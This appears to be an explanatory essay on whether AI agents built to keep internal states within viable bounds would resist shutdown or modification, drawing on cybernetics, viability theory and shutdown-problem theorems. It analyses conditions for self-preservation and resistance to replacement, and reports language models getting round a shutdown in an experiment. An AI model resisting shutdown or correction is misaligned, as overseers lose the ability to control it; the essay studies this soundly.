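# Would an agent built to keep itself within viable bounds resist shutdown or modification?

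## Agents that keep their internal states within bounds

A homeostatic agent acts to keep some of its own internal quantities, such as temperature, stored energy or water content, within limits. Every animal is a homeostatic agent, and engineers build simple ones, such as thermostats. Some AI researchers have proposed building far more capable ones. The theory of these agents comes from physiology, cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines) and viability theory, a branch of mathematics.

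Most discussion of whether a capable machine would let people switch it off starts with reward maximisers, agents that choose the actions with the greatest expected total reward. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different final goals give such agents reason to pursue the same means, including survival. Whether something similar is true of an agent that only has to stay within bounds depends on exactly what its goal is.

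### From a thermostat to an animal

A thermostat on a bath of warm water turns the heating up when the bath cools and down when it gets too warm. If the device is set to 37°C and something pushes the temperature up to 40°C, the bath comes back down to 37°C. That target value is called the set-point. The temperature controls the heater, which in turn changes the temperature, and this loop is called feedback. The device responds to the gap between the actual temperature and the set-point, with no model of the bath and no plan. If someone turns the dial, the bath simply follows the new setting.

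An animal keeps many internal quantities within bounds at once, and dies if it fails badly enough. In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) gave the example of blood glucose. Below about 0.06 per cent, the tissues are starved of their main fuel, and above about 0.18 per cent, other harm sets in. When the level falls, adrenaline makes the liver release its stores, and appetite rises. When the level climbs too far, insulin makes the liver take glucose back, muscles and skin absorb some, and the kidneys excrete the excess. Other mechanisms of this kind involve the animal's surroundings. Ashby saw no difference of principle between a thirsty fish, which only has to swallow, and a thirsty antelope, which has to search, travel and find a way down to the river.

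He also wanted a definition of survival that an experimenter could check. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one has no consequences, but a drop in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 soon kills him. An animal's essential variables are those, like blood pressure, that must stay within limits for it to keep working. On this definition, an animal survives as long as its behaviour takes no essential variable outside its limits.

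The viable set is the set of internal states in which every essential variable is within its limits. McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, express it as a test that returns "true" for every state in which the agent is alive and "false" for every other state. They distinguish dying, which happens over time inside the viable set, from death, the moment the state crosses the set's edge.

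A homeostatic objective penalises any distance from its set-points, while a viability objective only requires the agent to stay inside the viable set and treats all states in it as equally good. For example, if a robot's motor works anywhere between 0°C and 80°C and has a set-point of 40°C, the homeostatic objective penalises a temperature of 60°C and so gives the robot a reason to cool the motor. The viability objective gives no such reason, because 60°C is within the working range.

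*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) requires, among other things, that the system's own actions affect an essential variable and that the variable can carry the system towards its end. Being vulnerable to damage is not enough. The paper's counterexample is a language model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Someone can damage the weights, but the model neither avoids nor repairs the damage, so they are not essential variables on this definition.

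### The homeostat

A thermostat that heats a bath works only if its maker has connected it the right way round. If one part is reversed, a small drop in temperature turns the heating down, which cools the bath further. Animals seem to solve this problem without a maker. A kitten may at first paw at a fire as if it were a mouse, but later it sits at the right distance to keep its skin warm, though nobody has rewired its brain. Ashby thought he could explain this change mechanically, and he built a machine, the homeostat, to test his explanation.

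The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to its magnet's deviation from the centre, and the currents it received turned its own magnet. Adjustable settings controlled how much of each current got through and with which sign, and this determined whether the magnets all settled at the centre or swung further and further from it. Ashby put these settings on a 25-position stepping switch in each unit, which gave 390,625 combinations, and took their values from a table of random numbers. If a magnet swung past about 45 degrees, a relay closed and that unit's switch stepped from position to position until the magnet came back.

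The machine found stable settings by trial and error, and no part of it calculated which setting would help. In a run with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection by hand. The magnet moved out of bounds, the switch changed position, and the first new value happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three values failed before a fourth worked. With two units, he reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, and the machine reached a setting that compensated by reversing the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. He also joined two magnets with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he designed the machine. The machine found settings that were stable with the fibre in place but unstable once he removed it.

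Ashby called a system like this ultrastable and compared it with an autopilot. An ordinary autopilot connected to the ailerons in reverse would keep worsening every roll, while an ultrastable one would do so only until the growing deviation triggered its switches.

The homeostat had no representation of its operator or of anything else, but it countered changes that its operator had made on purpose. It did so by discarding its own settings, which changed its wiring and brought its magnets back within their limits. An agent can therefore keep a variable in bounds without protecting the particular mechanism that keeps it there.

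### States that are inside the set and already doomed

Being inside the viable set now does not guarantee a way of staying there. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin made this point precise with the viability kernel. As Aubin (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, defines it, the kernel of a set K contains the states in K from which at least one possible course of events stays in K for ever. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, in *Viability Kernel Approximation*, write it in a form close to this:

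Viab(K) = { x ∈ K : there is a u such that φ(t, x, u) ∈ K for all t ≥ 0 }

Here x is the starting state, u is a course of action over time, and φ(t, x, u) is the system's state at time t.

A toy case shows the difference between K and its kernel. A robot has a battery that holds ten units of charge. Each time step uses one unit, whether the robot moves or waits, and the robot stops working if the charge reaches zero. Once at its charger, it can refill and stay. K, the viable set, is every state with charge above zero. If the robot is six steps from the charger with four units left, it is in K and every part works, but its battery will be empty in four steps whichever way it goes. To be in the kernel, the robot needs more units of charge than it has steps to travel. With four units and three steps to go, it can just make it. If it then waits for one step, it has three units and three steps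 to go, and it can no longer avoid running out of charge, though nothing has failed yet.

Aubin notes that Henri Poincaré called the region of doomed states the "shadow" of K. The kernel assumes that the agent can choose its course. For disturbances that no actor controls, Aubin defines a stricter set, the invariance kernel, which contains only the states from which every possible course stays in K. For the agent, being shut down by a person is more like a disturbance than a choice.

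Both sets are hard to compute. The usual algorithms work on a grid of states, which grows very large beyond four or five dimensions. No simulation of finite length can confirm that a trajectory stays viable forever. An agent with many essential variables will have to use an approximation.

### Correcting and anticipating

The robot that is three steps from the charger with four units left would run out of charge if it followed a simple rule such as "go to the charger when the charge drops below two". By the time the rule detected a deviation, it would be too late to correct it. Physiologists have argued over a similar point for decades, using the terms homeostasis and allostasis.

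The physiologist Walter Cannon defined homeostasis in 1929 as the maintenance and defence of vital quantities. It was first explained as a reactive process, according to *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation* (Ramsay and Woods, 2014). For example, when blood oxygen drops, sensors detect the drop and breathing speeds up. In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer proposed allostasis as an alternative, in which the body predicts what it will need and changes the level it defends. For example, the pancreas releases insulin before an expected meal, so that blood glucose rises less afterwards. *Allostasis* (2012) gives the example of an animal that moves to a warmer place before it cools.

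In his chapter for Schulkin (2004), *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation*, Sterling argues that the targets themselves move. His evidence includes a day-long record of one adult's blood pressure, which stayed around 110/70 for two hours, fell to 80/50 as he dozed in a lecture, jumped to 150/70 when someone jabbed him with a pin, and dropped as low as 55/30 while he slept. Sterling interprets the average as the most frequent demand on the system rather than a fixed set-point.

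Researchers still dispute how new the idea of allostasis is. Ramsay and Woods point out that neither Cannon nor his predecessor Claude Bernard claimed an unchanging set-point, and that many current accounts of homeostasis already include learned anticipation. They cite one critic who holds that allostasis adds nothing. Whoever is right, the distinction is useful for artificial agents, because a designer can build a machine that only corrects deviations (homeostasis in the narrow sense) or one that anticipates them and shifts its own targets (allostasis). If a machine already shifts its own targets, it is less clear what a technician alters by changing one.

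### Policy, horizon and terminal state

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Its horizon is how far into the future it takes consequences into account.

The robot with four units of charge and three steps to go shows how an agent's choice can depend on its horizon. The robot can set off now or wait one step first. Its charge stays above zero for the next three steps either way, so an agent with a viability objective and a three-step horizon has no reason to prefer either option. At the fourth step, the robot runs out of charge if it waited, but is refilling if it left at once. With a four-step horizon, the same objective therefore favors leaving at once.

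A terminal state is one from which an agent cannot continue. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) describe it as a state in which the agent's sensors, policy and actuators no longer function. They call an agent "mortal" if its world contains such states, and consider its integrity compromised once every policy would lead it into one. They propose building mortal agents with a drive to maintain themselves over long periods, and suggest that these agents may be more robust and more trustworthy than present systems. If such agents are built, how they respond to an off switch will matter a good deal.

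An ordinary shutdown is only loosely a terminal state, since someone can switch a robot off in the evening and on again in the morning. Christov-Moore and colleagues allow that outsiders may restore a system, but hold that a terminal state is irreversible from the agent's own perspective. A designer could give a robot a model that represents being off as either permanent or temporary. The neutral term "off state" here means the agent's condition after shutdown, as its own objective or model represents it.

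### Two kinds of resistance

An agent resists shutdown or modification if it spends effort or gives something up to prevent it. For example, an agent resists shutdown if it takes a longer route to stay away from the person who can switch it off. Resisting modification means trying in the same way to prevent a change to its set-points, limits, model of the world or policy, where the change would leave it running.

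An agent might resist modification without resisting shutdown, or the reverse. A robot might let anyone turn it off for the night but hide from the technician who wants to lower its target charge. Another might accept every adjustment but block the door to the room with the power switch. A machine that fails to cooperate only because it has no mechanism for receiving new settings is not resisting in this sense.

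For a reward maximiser, survival is a means to an end. An essay published by Human Progress quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A robot that no longer had coffee to fetch would lose that reason to survive. The essay expresses doubt that designed machines will develop a robust drive to survive, but says evolution has made staying alive, which it equates with homeostatic equilibrium, the central immediate aim of organisms. A machine built to keep its energy and temperature within limits looks closer to an organism than to the coffee robot. For animals, at least, defence against attackers serves the same purpose as feeding. A classification of behaviour that Ashby reproduces lists fight, flight and the capture of food under self-maintenance.

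Building survival into an agent's goal might make resistance more likely, since the agent would have a reason to resist without needing any other aim. It might also make resistance less likely, because an agent can fully meet the goal of staying within bounds, and a robot switched off with a full battery at room temperature still has its charge and temperature within bounds. Or the agent could protect particular variables while leaving its settings open to change, much as the homeostat kept its magnets near the centre by changing its wiring.

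## The argument for reward maximisers, and which premises carry over

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals may still do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to share certain drives, including self-protection. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

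### What the argument needs

Bostrom starts from an agent with a final goal (one it pursues for its own sake) that extends into the future. If the agent is still running later, it can often make success more likely. So it has a reason now to keep running, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

To predict that such an agent will resist shutdown, one needs two more premises. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, include one of them when they restate Omohundro's case with a paperclip maximiser, a machine that always does whatever it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. It has an incentive to preserve itself if it predicts that its destruction would mean fewer paperclips. The other premise is about cost. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, remarks that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not likely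 to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. In full, the argument needs all of these:

- The agent has a goal that depends on the future.
- If it keeps running, it can do something for that goal.
- If it stops, the goal will fare worse, because nothing else will do the work as well.
- Preventing the shutdown costs the agent less than it gains.

Bostrom's argument about goals is similar. An agent that keeps its present final goals is more likely to work toward them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or drop part of a goal that takes up too much storage. Omohundro also discusses exceptional systems that have reason to modify their own goals.

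The battery-powered robot with a viability objective only has to keep its charge above zero. The first two premises hold for it because its goal depends on the future and it has to be running to get to the charger. The premise about cost also carries over unchanged. The remaining premise is that the goal fares worse if the agent stops. For the paperclip maximiser, this is a factual claim about who else makes paperclips, but for the robot it depends largely on whether its objective counts the off state as inside the viable set. The robot has a reason to prevent a change to its goal only if it predicts that the change would later take it out of the set it is now trying to stay in.

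The robot's goal has a ceiling, since nothing is better for it than staying inside the set, but it can still gain by making that outcome more certain. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the machine keeps checking as long as no other action has a higher expected value. Similarly, a robot that is 99.9 per cent sure of staying viable still has something to gain. The ceiling makes that gain small, so a small cost can outweigh it.

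A goal about one place also does not confine an agent's activity to that place. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe of separate regions, where the agent can spend resources in each region and sometimes get more back. They show that if the agent does not care what happens in a region, and can exploit it with resources it was not otherwise using and without permanently losing resources, exploiting it is never worse than leaving it alone. For the robot, everything outside its own body is such a region. But the robot has a positive reason to exploit it only if the extra resources improve its chance of staying viable.

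### Counting reward functions

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out a simplified version. The agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards discounted. A policy's value is the sum of the states' rewards, each multiplied by the policy's discounted count of visits to that state. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself.

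In the example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Once inside a room, it can move around but cannot leave. If it shuts down, its only possible future is to stay in a single state for ever. The right-hand room also contains states where the agent can stay for ever, as well as others it can move between. If we ignore the names of the states, the right-hand room therefore offers the same future as shutdown, plus others.

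Turner and colleagues use this to compare reward functions. If we reassign any reward function's values among the states in every possible way, the theorem implies that at least as many of the resulting versions favour entering the room as favour shutdown. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. They concluded that agents optimising their average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible.

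Thorstad objects that an agent maximises its own reward function, not the reshuffled versions of it. His example is an agent that values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2, two in the right room at 1 and the rest at 0, and so shuts down. Most reshufflings of those numbers would make it stay on, but we can infer little from this about what the agent will do, or about how easily its designers could have ended up with a different one.

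The objection matters a good deal for a viability objective, because that is one particular function. The example has eight states, and the agent is running in seven of them. If the objective gives 1 to each running state and 0 to shutdown, reshuffling the values can put the single 0 on any of the eight states. If the 0 is on shutdown, every optimal policy avoids shutdown. If it is on a running state, shutting down is optimal, but so is staying on, because the agent can avoid the bad state while running. Staying on is therefore optimal in all eight versions and shutdown in seven. The theorem holds, but only the version that treats being off as failure gives the agent a reason to resist. If the designer gives shutdown a 1 as well, all eight values are the same and reshuffling them changes nothing.

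Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is an easy solution to the shutdown problem, or a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland much like shutdown, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. The second possibility clearly holds for an agent with a viability objective, since it values a thousand equally good states no more than one.

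Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) tried to connect the counting argument to training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have made it perform optimally in training. In an unfamiliar state where the agent can shut down, most of those functions favour staying on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds the assumption implausible because models carry over what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. There is no such uncertainty about the function if a designer writes a viability objective directly into an agent, but there is if the agent has to learn the objective from examples, which may well not include being switched off.

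### Preferences about a shutdown button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks what follows if an agent has any preference about its shutdown button, rather than counting reward functions. The agent can leave the button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g. It can also try to prevent people from pressing it, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause them to press it, which raises the probability to h.

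His First Theorem is that an agent that prefers the button to remain unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the gain from prevention is

(g − f) × (utility of staying on − utility of being off).

If trying to prevent shutdown lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.1, and staying on is worth 10 units more than being off, the expected gain is 8 units. If the two outcomes are worth the same, the expected gain is zero.

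The theorem also covers agents that do not maximise expected utility. In Thorstad's account, it rests on six assumptions. The agent's preferences between two options do not depend on what else is available, and they are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). It prefers a higher chance of a better result, and does not mind moving probability between equally good results. It predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them. It cares about whether it has tampered with the button only because of the effects.

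The First Theorem doesn't depend on why the agent prefers to stay on, so it applies unchanged to a viability objective. If the objective ranks running above being off, the robot will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, just as the paperclip maximiser would.

The Second Theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. A viability objective might escape this result because it makes no distinctions among viable states. But a robot that only keeps its battery charged does no useful work. If its designer adds a task, the robot will distinguish between better and worse futures, and shutdown may affect which one it gets. Indifference is also fragile, as Thornley notes. If an agent is indifferent between two options, even a slight improvement to one makes it prefer that one.

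According to the Third Theorem, agents patient enough to be useful will give up something now to influence the button later, and the more patient they are, the more they will give up. The robot's patience corresponds to its horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. If it looks only three steps ahead, it has no reason to use charge to prevent a shutdown planned for the tenth step, but it may have a reason if it looks a hundred steps ahead.

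Thorstad's main criticism of Thornley's argument is that it leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it has picked up, but drops it when he asks. An agent that cares about what people want may likewise prefer to stay on but still comply with a request to shut down. The request is also evidence that carrying on could turn out badly. Thorstad makes a related point about instrumental convergence. Survival may help with one of an agent's goals, but the agent may have many others, including respect for people's preferences, so this does not show that it will pursue survival overall.

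Such replies are less reassuring about a robot with only a viability objective, because that objective doesn't include what people want. A request to shut down matters to the robot only as information about its own essential variables, for example if the person has noticed a fault in its battery. The designer would have to add something to make it willing to comply out of respect for the person.

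Thorstad is mainly arguing about existential catastrophe, and he accepts that some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations. His evidence includes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the three leading models they tested stopped resisting once told that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. The resistance looks more like an attempt to finish an assigned task than a sign of valuing survival for its own sake.

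### Agents with random goals

Another way to test the thesis is to assume nothing about an agent's goals and ask what it would probably do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) represents a choice as a tree whose branches end in outcomes. At each position in the tree, the agent can bring about certain lotteries, or probability distributions over the outcomes. One position gives the agent more power than another if it makes available every lottery the other does and at least one more. An agent that chooses by expected utility, with a randomly generated utility function, is more likely to choose the position that gives it more power.

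If the agent dies, it is left with a single lottery over what happens without it. If it survives, it could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too, so survival gives it more power. Tarsney admits that this idealises a little, but it idealises too much for an agent whose goal concerns its own states. A robot that is off and a robot that is running but idle may have the same effect on the rest of the world, but they differ in what the viability objective measures. The argument works for the robot only if it could also switch itself off later, because then staying on keeps both outcomes available.

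Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, with the rest equally likely. An agent that finds nine outcomes good and one bad should rule out the bad one, which guarantees a good outcome. An agent that finds only one outcome good should raise the probability of that one, since ruling out another would leave the good outcome with only an 11 per cent chance. Tarsney calls the first kind of agent "easy to please". An agent with a viability objective is of this kind, so it has a use for power to avoid a few bad outcomes, but not for power to reach the very best.

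Gallow also gives his agent random desires, but lets it care about how an outcome came about as well as the outcome itself. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, and desires drawn from a normal distribution, it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one illustration, the probabilities of its choosing each of three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Gallow finds that an agent facing a series of choices is biased towards keeping its desires and having more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, and suggests that if the agent is novel and disruptive, keeping it alive may leave more to chance than ending its life.

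Gallow and Tarsney reach different results on survival largely because being dead and being alive but idle can lead to the same outcome in Tarsney's idealisation, whereas different acts never lead to the same outcome in Gallow's model. Gallow's model is a better fit for an agent that cares about its own states, but the bias towards certainty he describes does not carry over to a viability objective. That objective scores an act only by the total probability of staying inside the viable set, so an act that could leave the robot in any of a thousand viable states scores the same as one that is sure to lead to a particular viable state.

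### Replacement, copies and pauses

A paperclip maximiser values survival only as a means of making paperclips, so it should accept being replaced if that would produce more of them. Suppose it expects to make 1,000 more paperclips, and its owners want to replace it with a model that would make 1,500. If it is sure that the new model has the same goal, it should help with the replacement. If the new model might have a different goal and make no paperclips, it should accept only if the probability of a shared goal is above two thirds. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement of Omohundro's argument, uses this kind of doubt to explain why systems that have copied themselves will usually still want to survive. Each system is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

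The robot with a viability objective has no such reason to accept a replacement, however good or trustworthy the new model is. The new robot's full battery doesn't recharge the old robot's. If the old robot's objective counts being off as failure, nothing about its successor makes up for that. An agent with survival as a final goal is therefore harder to persuade to accept a replacement than one that values survival only as a means to another goal.

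This assumes that it is clear which states are the robot's own. If someone copies its software to a second body, the designer has to decide which battery the objective refers to. If it refers only to the original battery, the copy is irrelevant. If it refers to the batteries of all robots running the software, the exact wording matters. Suppose each robot has a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the other. If the goal is for at least one robot to stay viable, adding a second raises the chance of success from 90 to 99 per cent, and switching off one of the two only lowers it back to 90. If the goal is for every robot to stay viable, each new copy lowers the chance of success, which is 81 per cent with two robots. If the goal is to have as many viable copies as possible, it has no upper limit, and the agent has become a maximiser of copies.

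Bostrom suggests that keeping the same goals may be a key part of survival for software that can change bodies and copy itself. This does not settle the matter for the robot, because its goal already refers to its own states, and we have to know which states are its own before we can say whether the goal has survived.

Whether the robot has a reason to prevent a pause also depends on how its objective counts time. If the objective includes only the steps when the robot is running, a month in storage counts as no time. The robot then has a reason to charge its battery beforehand, in case the battery drains in storage, but no reason to prevent the pause. If the objective counts calendar time, it must give the month some score. Restoring the robot from yesterday's backup erases a day of memories, but that does not affect an objective about charge and temperature.

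### How a means can become an end

An agent can also come to treat survival as a final goal without anyone intending it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies agents that learn a reward function from people's choices. When people compare two short pieces of behaviour, they often prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. A common method of learning rewards assumes that they are judging only what happens within each piece, so it gives a high reward to positions that are useful only as a means.

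Their main example has a waiting state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward, after which the agent returns to the waiting state. Suppose the goal's reward is 100, and each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds one time in a hundred. An agent that always tries to move on earns about 0.97 per step on average. Suppose the learned reward function wrongly gives the stepping stone a reward of 5. Staying there forever then appears to earn 5 per step, while moving on appears to earn only about 1.03. The agent stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind has the same effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. They also cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent that had to climb a ladder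 on the way to a key stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

They apply this to shutdown with a perverse example. If people want the agent to switch itself off and reward it for steps in that direction, it may learn to value the steps and stay on so that it can keep taking them. The same problem seems possible in more ordinary cases. If people training a robot prefer the runs in which it keeps its battery charged, because a charged robot can get more done, it may learn to value the charge itself. It would then have something like a homeostatic objective that nobody chose to give it.

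A designer who gives a robot a viability objective does much the same thing on purpose. The designer wants the robot to keep working so that it can do something useful, but the robot's goal is only to keep working. If it can stay at its charger for ever, the objective gives it no reason to leave.

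## How the objective scores being switched off

The goal "keep the charge within bounds" doesn't settle whether the battery-powered robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it only describes a robot that is running. A designer who turns the goal into a formula also has to choose the formula's value when the robot is off, and may do so without noticing.

### Five scoring rules for one robot

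Suppose the robot's battery has a set-point of 50 units and limits of 20 and 80. The robot looks ten steps ahead, and while it runs, its charge is typically 10 units from the set-point. Someone is about to switch it off for all ten steps. The numbers are made up, but each rule in the table is a possible way to write the same goal.

| Scoring rule | Staying on | Off | The robot prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
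| Squared deviation from the set-point, counted only while running | −1,000 | 0 | being off |
| Squared deviation, with the charge read as zero when off | −1,000 | −25,000 | staying on |
| One point for each step within the limits, none when off | 10 | 0 | staying on |
| Probability of never leaving the limits, with off counted as leaving | 0.904 | 0 | staying on |
| Probability of never leaving the limits, with off counted as inside | 0.904 | 1 | being off |

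In the first two rows, each step of running adds a penalty of 10² = 100. If the formula stops adding penalties at shutdown, the robot receives none while it is off. If its software records a missing reading as zero, each step off adds a penalty of 50² = 2,500. The last two rows assume a 1 per cent chance at each step that the charge leaves its limits, so the chance of staying within them for ten steps is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904.

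The two rules about squared deviation are homeostatic objectives, and the other three are viability objectives. Either kind can produce a robot that resists shutdown or one that seeks it. By Thornley's First Theorem, the last column also shows whether the robot will try to prevent or cause shutdown.

When resisting shutdown would make it harder for the robot to stay within its limits, the size of the gap between the scores for staying on and being off matters too. The robot whose charge reads as zero when off would rather run for ten steps on a single unit of charge, far below its lower limit, than be off. The robot that earns a point per step would accept an escape that kept it within its limits for only one step of the ten. If the score is the probability of staying within limits and off counts as leaving them, being off scores zero, so the robot would resist for any chance above zero,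 even one in a million.

Under that last rule, if shutdown is certain to come at the eighth step, the probability of never leaving the limits is zero whatever the robot does. It therefore has no reason to delay the shutdown by one step, or even to recharge in the meantime. Postponing the shutdown to the eleventh step, just past the horizon, would restore the probability to 0.904. By contrast, a robot that earns a point per step would gain from every step of delay.

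Christov-Moore and colleagues propose an objective like this, defining an agent's health as its likelihood of avoiding terminal states over some time horizon. They acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist "might resist shutdown or correction", but suggest that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. A designer could also count being off as within the limits so that the robot accepts shutdown, but in this example the robot goes further and seeks it.

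A fixed score for being off can't keep the robot exactly indifferent to shutdown, because the score for staying on changes with circumstances. With squared deviations, the designer could subtract 100 for each step the robot is off, so that staying on and being off both score −1,000. But if the charger is slow one day and the robot expects to be 11 units from its set-point, staying on scores −1,210 and it prefers to be off. If it expects to be 9 units away, staying on scores −810 and it resists shutdown.

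Adding a task makes it harder to balance the scores for staying on and being switched off. The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes subtracting a homeostatic penalty from an agent's ordinary reward, partly so that success at the task cannot make up for severe internal instability. Suppose the battery robot receives a reward of 150 per step for its work and scores zero when off. With a deviation of 10, its net score is 50 per step, so it prefers to stay on and could resist shutdown. With a deviation of 15, its net score is -75 per step, so it prefers to be off and could seek shutdown.

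### A penalty that is also a probability

Squared deviation and the probability of survival look like different goals, but they can come from the same formula. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, simulated an agent whose best battery level was 60. Its probability of surviving a step was

exp(−(E − 60)²/1000)

where E was its charge. As a reward, he gave it the logarithm of this probability, which is −(E − 60)²/1000, a squared deviation. Adding up logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the total for a given course of events is the logarithm of the chance of surviving all of it.

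The agent lived on a grid of nine squares with one food object and one poisonous one, and didn't know at first which was which. Eating the poison halved its chance of surviving the step. The agent used reinforcement learning, finding out by trial and error which actions brought the most reward. It learned to eat the food, avoid the poison and keep its battery near 60. An agent that chose actions at random typically lasted no more than 25 steps.

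Yoshida did not consider an off switch, but we can extend his formula to the battery robot by replacing 60 with 50. At a deviation of 10, the logarithm of the robot's chance of survival is −0.1 per step and −1 over ten steps, so it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving all ten. The −1 is the table's −1,000 divided by 1,000. A score of 0 on this scale is the logarithm of 1, or certain survival, so a formula that stops adding penalties at shutdown treats a robot that is off as one that cannot die. If the designer counted being off as death instead, its score would be the logarithm of 0, which is minus infinity and worse than any finite penalty.

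Yoshida's own agent didn't learn to die, even though its rewards were never positive and stopped when it died. This is probably because the immediate penalty for eating the poison was larger than the future penalties it could escape. Eating the poison brought a penalty of about 0.69 and only a 50 per cent chance of death. At a typical deviation of 5 units, all the agent's future penalties together came to about 0.5, because it discounted the future heavily. An off switch is different because it lets an agent escape future penalties without first incurring a large one.

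### Reward for getting closer to the set-point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a model of how animals learn to meet their bodily needs. It rewards an agent for reducing its deviation, rather than penalising the deviation itself. They first define the drive, a measure of how far the agent's internal state is from its set-points:

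D(Hₜ) = ( Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ,ₜ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

Here Hₜ is the agent's internal state at time t, hᵢ,ₜ is the level of its i-th internal quantity, and hᵢ* is the set-point of that quantity. The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive rises. When both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance from the set-points. The reward for a step is the fall in drive:

rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

A meal brings a positive reward to a hungry animal but a negative reward to one that is already full, because it takes the full animal past its set-point.

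Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward also keeps the animal stable, provided that it discounts the future. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on. For any path that ends at the set-point, most terms cancel and the total becomes

discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of later deviations

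The agent can't change D₀, so the path with the most reward is also the path with the least deviation. Without discounting (γ = 1), the deviation term disappears, so a path through dangerous states yields the same total reward as a safe one that starts and ends in the same states.

The drive function has no limits and no special value for death. In one simulation, Keramati and Gutkin started 100,000 agents at 30 units from the set-point and let each take 1,500 steps. None got further than 61 units from it. The agents had no representation of a fatal level, but they stayed away from extremes because they had learned that moving outwards brought a negative reward.

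The proof covers only paths that end at the set-point, and Keramati and Gutkin do not discuss shutdown. Their algebra is easy to extend, though. Suppose someone switches the agent off at step T, and it receives no reward after that. The same cancellation gives

discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²Dᵀ⁻¹) − γᵀ⁻¹Dᵀ

where Dᵀ is the drive at the moment of shutdown. Because γᵀ⁻¹ equals (1 − γ)(γᵀ⁻¹ + γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + …), the last term is exactly what the agent would lose by staying at deviation Dᵀ for ever. The formula treats the last deviation as frozen.

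We can use this to compare being switched off now with running indefinitely. Being off brings no further reward, while staying on is worth

present deviation − discounted average of future deviations

The agent therefore has a reason to resist only if it expects to be closer to its set-point, on average, than it is now. Suppose the battery robot expects an average deviation of 10. If its charge is 50, staying on is worth −10, so it prefers to be off. If its charge is 30, staying on is worth +10, and it would give up to 10 units of reward to keep running. At 40 it is indifferent.

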